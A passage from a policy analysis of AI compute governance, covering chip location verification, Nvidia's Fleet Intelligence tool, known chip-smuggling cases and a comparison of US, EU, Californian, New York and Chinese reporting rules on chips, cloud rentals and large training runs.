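The obvious remedy is to count compute cumulatively, so that each model's total would include the compute used to train the models it came from and to produce its data. A tracing chain suits this approach because a new model's certificate could include its parent's fingerprint, which would let the verifier trace the model's ancestry. *Beyond Training* describes a detailed framework for cumulative thresholds under the EU's AI Act, separate from the Act's own counting rules. The framework covers only training and leaves open how to police inference.

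Applied literally, cumulative counting would cover far too many people. A student who spent an afternoon adjusting an open model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to declare a run, because all of the model's earlier compute would count. The rule therefore needs a minimum, such as a 1% addition to a model's compute. But fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model for a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to Ansari. It would usually be exempt even when it made a model more dangerous. A developer could also double a model's compute in about 70 exempt steps, unless the rule added up all the work since the last declaration.

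Another company's compute is harder to count. Dodge and Hochberg assert that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. Whether or not they are right, a developer that collects another company's outputs can't know how much compute went into them, and its own chip-hours don't include that compute. Cumulative counting works best inside one company that keeps full transcripts, and it has not been put into practice across companies and borders.

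### Who holds the records

With a complete chain, a government or international body would see who has large amounts of compute and what they use it for. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation, and centralise information and power. A ministry could use the records to favour one company over another, or to learn about a competitor's plans before granting a permit. If the ministry also issued chip licences, it could shut a company down.

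Governments already have some of this power. According to Dodge and Hochberg, vaguely worded guidance from the US Commerce Department in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from public release. The department didn't need records of chip-hours to do this, but with them officials could act against a model while it was still in training, when the public would know little about it.

The remedies for the earlier objections strengthen this one. Barnett's plan would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, and his research limits would bring inspectors into contact with individual scientists. Each cut in the threshold would bring in smaller clusters. At 320 chips, the figure in the table's third row, a scheme meant for a few companies would be close to covering universities and small businesses. That many chips have about the same computing power as 970 gaming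 cards, by Baker and colleagues' conversion, assuming that each chip is about as fast as an H100.

Monitoring may also push work elsewhere, since a company that dislikes the cost or the exposure can keep its largest runs on declared clusters and move the rest. Inference is the easiest to move because, as Barnett notes, a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a few. Hidden stocks and runs spread over many small sites are also hard to detect, but a government could keep unmonitored chips openly too. Barnett expects that some states may refuse to open military data centres, or may stockpile chips before restrictions begin. An exempt military cluster of 10,000 chips, running at 40% utilisation, could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, more than the threshold in the example. Harack and colleagues want verification tools that could protect secrets well enough to be used at such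 sites, but states would first have to agree to install them.

The best reply to the worry about power is to keep the scheme as narrow as Baker and colleagues propose, with confidential checks and joint approval of any enforcement. It could still cover a lot of AI compute, because most of it is in relatively few large data centres.

These guardrails are sensible, but nobody has tried them on a large compute-monitoring scheme. They also depend on governments keeping the scope fixed, but a falling threshold would require governments to widen it every year or two, deciding each time how many more people to watch.

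## Can every large stock of chips be tied to a holder and a place?

Any threshold assumes that the verifier knows where the chips are and who has them. As of December 2026, nobody knew this for the world's whole stock. Tracking is most feasible for newly made chips, because a few factories make nearly all of them and Nvidia's latest generations can sign proof of their identity. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, some of which have disappeared from the records.

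*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to track a chip's location. International inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in. Alternatively, each chip could report its own location remotely. That reveals less about the site but requires tamper-resistant hardware.

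Inspections and remote reports both begin with a chip whose location the verifier already knows, at the factory or at a first inspection. Inspections therefore fail if smugglers take chips before the chips reach an inspected site, and remote reports fail if a factory leaves out the reporting mechanism.

### How a signed reply limits a chip's distance

Location verification usually relies on timing. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time *t* between sending and receiving. The signal has to travel both ways, so

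maximum distance = signal speed × *t* / 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip connected by fibre is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away. A radio link carries signals at almost the full speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. A verifier who expects cheating should use the larger figure, because a cheater could use a radio link.

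Delays can only make the chip look further away. Slow routers, indirect cables and the signing add to *t*, so a chip 50 km from the landmark might also take 10 milliseconds to reply. The verifier can't safely subtract an allowance for these delays, because someone with faster equipment could use it to make a chip look closer than it is. Each millisecond wrongly subtracted would hide up to 150 km.

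Whether 1,500 km is precise enough depends on where the landmark server is. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. The same reply to a server in Hanoi wouldn't rule out China, because Guangzhou is only about 800 km away. The Chinese border is less than 150 km from Hanoi, so a chip in the city would have to answer in under a millisecond to show that it was still in Vietnam. Using several landmarks narrows the chip's possible location, because it must be within the distance limit for each one.

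The method is cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that it would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers near the world's main data centres, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s using Google's cloud servers, so existing equipment may be enough in some places. Satellite navigation is a poor substitute because its signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake.

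A timed reply shows only where the private key is. Anyone who extracted the key could keep it on an ordinary computer near the landmark and move the chip to another country. Scher and Thiergart therefore regard protecting the key as the main security problem for remote location checks.

A location also doesn't identify the holder. Several companies may keep chips in the same data centre, and a limit of 1,500 km covers many data centres. The holder's name has to come from a chip registry, and the timed reply then confirms that the chip is somewhere near its registered address.

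### Chips that don't answer

A timing check works only if the chip is switched on, connected and set up to reply. It can't locate a chip that is in a warehouse crate, awaiting repair, running on a network with no link to the landmarks, or never enrolled by its owner.

Missing reports can still be useful evidence. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that if a large number of chips stopped reporting, the authorities would know something was wrong. How soon they would notice depends on how many chips normally stop reporting. The supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald studied replaced about 0.45% of its GPUs a year. At that rate, a registry of ten million chips would lose 45,000 a year to ordinary faults, or about 870 a week.

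The 30,000 chips in the example cluster would stand out clearly if they all stopped responding in one week, but they might not if the owner reported them as broken a few hundred at a time over a year, because the total would be smaller than the normal number of failures. Timing checks therefore need to be combined with the verified decommissioning that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends. Stored chips need something similar, such as sealed crates that inspectors count from time to time.

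### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia has put part of such a system into commercial use. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for managing data centres. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, Reuters reported at about that time that Nvidia had built an optional feature that would use the delay in reaching its servers to give a rough location, enough to indicate a country. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available, for free, in May 2026.

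The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, which means that it reports on the machine but can't change its settings. It reads:

- power use, temperature and any slowing caused by either
- how busy the chips are, and how much data moves through their memory
- faults in the chips, their memory and the links between them
- the versions of the drivers and firmware.

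The agent sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It collects only information about the state of the machine, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check this. The readings could show that a group of chips had been busy for 90 days, but not which model they had trained.

Attestation is a separate function in which a GPU measures its own firmware and configuration, once a day or whenever the customer asks, and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. A pass is strong evidence that a genuine, unaltered chip produced the signed result, provided that the chip's signing key is still secret.

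At the general release, Nvidia offered attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, its two newest generations. The agent also worked on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation. A later version added support for chips as old as the A100, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. For a chip without attestation, the record contains only what software on the owner's server reports. An owner with full control of that server could probably make it report a chip that wasn't there.

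The evidence for location is less clear. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that in version 1.1, customers enrolled their own machines and assigned each one to a "compute zone", which could be a data centre, a state or a country. Since version 1.4.1, the agent has assigned the zones automatically. But Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will check locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An auditor would need to know whether an entry came from a timed, signed reply or from a setting the customer could edit.

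Some newer features would be useful in an audit. Customers can obtain an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which guards against later changes but not against false entries. Customers can also have the system remove machines that have been offline for a set time, though this option is off by default. Nvidia keeps a list of the removed machines and still shows them in inventory reports, so there is a record of machines that go offline.

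Other features suit a management tool better than a legal record. The system keeps data for a year by default, and customers can change that period. One early version reported duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200 chips, an error that would have looked like fraud in a chip registry. Nvidia later fixed it.

### From management tool to condition of sale

Nvidia first used Fleet Intelligence as a condition of business in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that cloud companies there had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the tool was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used it.

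On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by BIS, the US export control agency. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

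Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. Nvidia's main leverage is its supply of new chips, which works only on companies that expect to buy again. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, said the company would promise to use the tool if this helped it get approval for sales there.

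Nvidia said the system covered over 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is more than three times the size of the example cluster but a small part of the stock, since Nvidia's cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Baker and colleagues assumed four million H100s when they estimated the cost of replacing them in 2025, and 100,000 is 2.5% of that. The system's share of all Nvidia's installed chips is probably lower, because the four million includes only H100s and is more than a year old.

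Coverage should rise as neoclouds enrol, but the requirement doesn't apply to American providers, to the large general-purpose cloud companies, or to developers and governments that run their own clusters. The tool also works only on Nvidia hardware, so Google's TPUs and Huawei's chips would need their own systems. Even when an enrolled chip's location is correct, it doesn't reveal who is using the chip, since a company can rent chips abroad without importing any.

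### How many chips have gone missing

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass through several buyers after Nvidia sells them. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them to China, but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

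US authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers through other countries, according to Tom's Hardware. The known cases in the table give some idea of the scale. The last column converts the value of each case into a number of H100s, using Rahman's figures of $25,000 for a chip alone and 1.64 times that, or $41,000, for a chip in a server.

| Case | Status | Value | Approximate number of H100s |
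|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that reached China over three months | Financial Times investigation | $1 billion | 24,000 |
| Servers that people linked to Super Micro helped divert | Allegation by US prosecutors | $2.5 billion | 61,000 |
| Megaspeed's purchases of hardware | Diversion unproven; the company denies wrongdoing | $4.6 billion | 112,000 |
| Trades through Southeast Asia, 2022–2025 | Identified by C4ADS, a non-profit research group | $13.4 million | 330 |

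The numbers in the last column are probably too high, because some of the chips were newer models that cost more, and smugglers add a markup. The rows can't be added together, because they may overlap and the Megaspeed row counts everything the company bought, wherever it ended up. C4ADS's small total shows how little an outsider can confirm transaction by transaction, compared with what investigators suspect.

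A tracing system would struggle with losses of this size. If one developer had obtained all the chips in the first row, it could have performed about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, more than seven times the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Smuggled chips go to many buyers, but Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a single shipment can reach 10,000 GPUs and go straight into a data centre. Such a shipment could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same period.

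The alleged Super Micro scheme also shows how an inspection can fail. Prosecutors say that participants falsified documents, prepared empty server cases as dummies, and shipped the real machines onward after the inspections. An inspector who only counted servers might have found the right number. A signed challenge would have exposed the dummies, because an empty case has no chip to respond.

In another case, Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that the server maker, Gigabyte, confirmed it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte's record of that delivery was correct, but it could not show where the servers went next. Since these chips support attestation, regular timed replies to a server in Malaysia would have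 narrowed down when they left the country, but only if the customer had installed the agent.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the most disputed case. Earlier in 2026 Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. At the December hearing he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. He also said Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after inspectors could not examine some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The US Justice Department is also investigating. Even an accurate count shows only where the chips were on the day of the visit.

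Nvidia has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of approved buyers and told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. These steps may reduce future smuggling, but they don't help find chips that have already been smuggled. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may have no formal records, so the financial and supply-chain checks that investigators normally use would miss them. He thinks the spread of AI hardware could become effectively irreversible.

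### Finding data centres that nobody declared

If a chip is missing from the registry, investigators can look for the building that houses it. Rahman argues that the sites needed for the biggest models use too much power and cover too much ground to escape power-grid monitoring and satellite imagery. If each chip in the example cluster needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, the whole cluster draws 42 MW. It would need a substantial grid connection or its own generators, and its cooling equipment would be visible from above and give off heat.

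Commercial records can provide another check. In April 2026, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract and gave 68.4 MW of capacity to another cloud provider. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is enough for about 49,000 chips. An auditor could compare this number with Megaspeed's purchases and, if it had bought more, ask where the rest were. A difference wouldn't prove diversion, since a company may use several sites and newer chips need more power.

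An inspector would still have to enter a suspect site to learn what it computes, and a site with a few hundred chips might not stand out. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips and use the search for secret data centres as a supplement. They add that chips are closer than buildings to the activity a treaty would regulate. They also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, because these have a strong record in other fields. A hidden site needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them could report it.

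To find chips that are unaccounted for, the verifier adds up all the chips the factories have made, subtracts those in the registry and those that owners have verifiably destroyed, and investigates the remainder. For new chips, it can check the factories' figures against their suppliers'. Barnett notes that only a handful of companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Since each type of chip needs a fixed amount of this memory, a factory that made extra chips in secret would also have to hide the extra memory it bought.

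The number of chips a registry misses matters more than the percentage. Barnett points out that a registry covering a large share of the stock could still leave out enough chips for a large training run. A registry that covered 99% of ten million chips would miss 100,000, enough for three clusters the size of the example. To miss fewer than 30,000, it would have to cover more than 99.7%. That coverage is difficult to reach for chips sold before the registry began, since resellers may have closed and owners may not know what they have. It is also difficult for chips made in China, because a rival would have to rely on records kept by Chinese factories and their suppliers.

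Even a government that had registered every chip would find it hard to prove this to a rival. It could open any site the rival named, but the rival might always suspect another site. Repeated inspections that found nothing, together with matching production figures, would lower that suspicion over time but couldn't remove it while either side refused access to military sites.

### Runs spread over many small sites

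A developer might also try to avoid owning a large site. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could spread a large training run over many sites, each too small to register under any existing or proposed rule. The simulation extrapolates well beyond published experiments at the largest scales, so its precise results are uncertain, but he considers the general finding robust.

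Spreading chips across small sites weakens the search for undeclared buildings much more than it weakens a chip registry. A rule that applies only to clusters above a certain size would miss every small site, but a registry that follows each chip from the factory would still list the chips. If those chips had to report their locations, the authorities could trace the sites one by one, and missing reports would alert them. To avoid detection, a developer would therefore need chips that had never been in the registry, which in practice means large-scale smuggling or a secret factory.

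A developer who spread a run over many sites would also need more chips, because the chips would exchange data over slower connections and combine their results less often. Suppose, for illustration, that this halved the useful work from each chip. Matching the example cluster would then take 60,000 chips instead of 30,000. If the world had ten million chips and the registry covered 99% of them, 100,000 would be unregistered, and the developer would have to acquire 60% of those without anyone noticing. A larger operation also costs more and involves more people, while using fewer chips for longer would give inspectors and informants more time to find it.

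Rahman recommends combining a registry with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work. He would also base registration thresholds on both a cluster's memory and its speed, to make small sites less useful for training large models.

The loss of efficiency makes the registry's task only slightly easier. In this illustration, the registry must still cover more than 99.4% of the total stock to keep the unregistered part below 60,000 chips. The servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme, at roughly 61,000 H100s, would exceed that limit on their own.

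## What the law makes sellers, cloud providers and developers report

A full chip registry would need new law, but several laws already make companies report on chips, cloud customers or large models. Lawmakers wrote them to keep chips away from China or to reduce the risks of powerful AI, not to trace compute, so each law covers one part of the chain and nobody designed them to work together.

### American reports that stopped or never began

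President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required two reports to the US Commerce Department. Companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations had to describe their plans, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second at peak.

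The example cluster of 30,000 chips would not have triggered either reporting duty. Its peak speed is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, less than a third of the cluster threshold, and its 90-day run comes to 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the model threshold. The run would have exceeded that threshold if it had lasted another week. For larger projects, the order required reports on who held a cluster and where it was, and on who was developing which model, but it did not require developers to say which cluster they used.

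In September 2024, BIS, part of the Commerce Department, proposed to make these reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify BIS if it had done a large training run or acquired a large cluster in the past quarter, or planned to within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. With six months' notice, BIS could have learned of a 90-day run before it started. But it would have relied on the companies' own answers, with no report from a cloud provider or chip seller to check them against.

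An earlier proposal, from January 2024, would have required such a report for foreign customers. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer. If a foreign customer rented chips to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, the provider would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. The proposal came closer than any other American text to linking a customer, a set of chips and a training run in a single document, but it would not have required the chips' serial numbers.

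President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made either proposal final.

### A chip quota for each country

The US government also tried to track chips by limiting how many could go abroad. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a way to approve foreign data centres in advance, so exporters wouldn't need a licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 built a worldwide system on this, which Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to rationing. Close allies had almost unrestricted access, arms-embargoed countries had none, and dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, had a national cap on imports.

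BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip in the example cluster performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 16,000 if those operations are on 16-bit numbers. The standard cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,000 such chips. A company with BIS's national authorisation could install more than six times its country's general allowance, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed.

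These quotas would have required a running total of the kind that compute accounting needs. A company with the "universal" authorisation had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. If it was headquartered in an allied country, it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries. BIS could have compared those notices with exporters' records to find countries that appeared to hold more chips than they had imported. But the quotas covered only chips, so a company could have stayed within its quota while renting every chip to an undisclosed developer.

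Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations, still showed the 60-day notice and the 25% limit in August 2026. BIS formally repealed them in November 2026, 18 months after its announcement, along with the authorisation for data centres.

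### Europe's notification duty

The European Union has the lowest compute threshold now in force. Under Articles 51 and 52 of its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when the total compute used to train a general-purpose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has two weeks to do so after the model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission asks developers to estimate the total before they start the main pre-training run, and to notify it then if the total will be over the threshold. The example cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than ten days.

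The guidelines accept two methods of estimation. One starts from the hardware and uses essentially the same formula as Avellar and Grunewald's provisioning audits. The other starts from the model's design. For a transformer, the standard type of language model, the formula is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The factor of six comes from counting about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the output of the example cluster. A checker with both figures could compare them, because the cluster figure is based on chip-hours and the model figure on parameters and tokens, but the guidelines let the developer choose one method.

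They also allow an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. For a declared run of 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 19 million of the cluster's chip-hours. This margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model is over the threshold, since few large models are close to it, but much too wide for finding a second training run hidden in the same cluster.

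The Act's preamble settles part of the dispute about what counts by including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total. The guidelines are more lenient for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if its changes take more than a third of the original's training compute. It could add about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 35 days on the example cluster, to a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP without having to notify anyone.

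The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. The Commission can demand technical documents, which must state the compute and time used for training, and it can evaluate the model. But the Act doesn't require an independent check of the FLOP figure. The notification also doesn't have to list the chips, their location or the cloud provider, so the Commission has no routine way to check the figure against anyone else's records.

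### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the time it releases such a model, a developer must publish a report describing the model, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

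Compute determines who has these duties, but the developer doesn't have to report the amount. A company that calculates a total of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations files nothing, so the state has no figure to question. SB 53 requires no audit, though its protections for employees who report serious dangers may help expose a false calculation. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model.

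California's compute count may also differ from Europe's. SB 53 includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. In the earlier example of a model built in stages, the total would be 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP without synthetic data and 11.0 × 10²⁵ with it. On a plain reading of SB 53, the model would be under California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, even though its European total would be above that figure.

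New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and it now uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and revenue limit for its main duties. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose register will list companies but not training runs or chips.

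China also requires registration, but the duty depends on the service a company offers. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if a service it offers to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people. The filing duty comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require the provider's name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. Neither text sets a compute threshold. The Interim Measures don't cover research models never offered to the public, so a developer could finish a very large training run without filing anything under them.

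### The November 2026 rules on renting chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy the best American chips could often rent them in a neighbouring country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of importers as their data centres began to serve Chinese customers. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, reverses that position for large amounts of AI compute.

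An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals 750 of the chips in the example cluster, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The American threshold is therefore strict compared with the European one, but it applies to the combined speed of the chips available to a customer, regardless of how long the customer uses them.

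BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres" that share resources and work as one, so splitting an order among sites doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. Forty unconnected sites with 750 chips each would match the example cluster in total, and none would exceed the limit. If a developer joined them for a single training run, they would arguably become linked. However, the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and each operator might see only its own 750 chips.

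The rule requires exporters to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls those customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal only as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before the sale. On either reading, a data centre with poor records may struggle to buy chips.

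Exporters may have to look beyond the paying customer. According to Holland & Knight, the licence requirement also covers a data centre that serves a permitted customer training models for a Chinese company. This addresses the use of front companies, which ordinary cloud records can miss. But an exporter would struggle to learn whose models the data centre's customer is training, and the rule provides no technical way to check.

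If a data centre starts providing more than the threshold to companies from embargoed countries after the chips are delivered, its operator must get a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing them. Sites that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. BIS reviews these applications case by case and could in principle make regular usage reports a condition of approval, which would give provisioning audits a legal basis.

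No licence is necessary if the data centre provides the compute only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, and someone files a report with BIS. This exemption is the only part of current US law that depends on what rented chips are computing. Recommenders also need training, so a checker who saw only how busy the chips were and how much power they drew might have trouble telling one from a language model.

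### What the sellers' reports contain

The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month. National Law Review lists the contents of these reports: the parties to the sale and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export category, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date.

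This is the most useful report now in force for tracing. It records who supplied how many chips of which type to whom, and it arrives within about a month of the sale. A serious omission is that the listed fields do not include a serial number for each chip. Every unit of a product shares the same stock number, so if a company reports 2,000 units in March and a reseller reports 2,000 in June, BIS can't tell from the forms whether these are the same chips.

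According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a January 2026 rule sets conditions on direct chip sales to China. The exporter must identify certain intended remote users if the buyer will rent the chips out, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

Reporting begins earlier for some chips, at the factory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories to report on the advanced chips they make for newer customers. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 743* shows that this requirement was still in the regulations in August 2026. The reports cover chips made for "authorized" designers, a category for companies that BIS has not yet fully approved. Nvidia is on the approved list, so they do not cover most of the world's AI chips.

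BIS may also have trouble enforcing the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, but Congress did not pass it. Opponents can argue that BIS has claimed a power it previously thought it lacked. BIS also contends that older rules already covered some rentals, such as those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it urges companies to disclose past violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. Any disclosures would still give BIS rare evidence about who rented large clusters before November 2026.

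### Where the reports meet

The table compares each rule with the four links. An entry means only that the rule produces some information about that link. None of the rules requires an independent audit of the compute it covers.

| Rule | Chip to holder | Holder to user | Chip-hours to workload | Workload to model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and quarterly proposal | Cluster's location and speed | – | – | Developer's training plans and test results | Order revoked; proposal stalled |
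| 2024 cloud proposal | – | Foreign customer's identity | Estimated operations, dates, chip type | – | Stalled |
| AI Diffusion rule | Total TPP by country or company | – | – | – | Never enforced; repealed |
| EU AI Act | – | – | Estimated total FLOP | Notice that a model is over 10²⁵ | In force |
| SB 53 | – | – | – | Public report on each new model | In force |
| RAISE Act | – | – | – | Safety documents and incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |
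| Chinese algorithm filing | – | – | – | Provider and type of algorithm | In force |
| US remote-access rule | Type, number and buyer, for some sales | Customer checks, which the exporter must obtain | Report on recommender systems only | – | In force |

US export rules supply most of the information about chips, while European and US state laws supply most of the information about models. The two middle columns, which should connect chips to models, are nearly empty. A checker could join two reports only if the same chip, customer, run or model appeared in both under the same name.

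**Chips.** The monthly BIS report counts units by product, while Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool keeps an inventory of individual machines. Adding serial numbers to the report would let BIS match a sale with a later resale, an inspection or a signed reply from the chip. Serial numbers would be the easiest of the missing identifiers to supply, since manufacturers already number their chips.

**Customers.** Company names are currently the best way to match these records. The BIS report names buyers and their parents, the exporter has information on the data centre's customers, and the European notification names the developer. Matching by name would often work for well-known companies and fail for shell companies or subsidiaries with similar names. Banks avoid this confusion with a standard 20-character code, the legal entity identifier, but the monthly report has no field for it.

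No current rule requires the developer and the cloud provider to use the same identifying number for a training run. The 2024 cloud proposal would at least have required reporting of the run's start and end dates.

A checker could match a European notification with a Californian report by the model's public name. Developers often update a model without changing its name, so a fingerprint of the weights would be more reliable, but none of these laws requires one.

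Suppose an American cloud company ships the example cluster to its own data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a European developer for 90 days. BIS receives a monthly report of 30,000 chips with a combined 480 million TPP. The Commission receives notice of a model trained with 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York receive nothing about the run, because it is below 10²⁶ FLOP. Malaysia may also receive a report, since its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

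All these reports could be accurate and still not show that the chips in Malaysia trained the model in Europe. The developer may have signed up with the cloud company months after the chips arrived, too late to be listed as an end user in the export report. The cloud company's bill for 64.8 million chip-hours is the document that connects the chips to the model, but no law in force requires either company to file it.

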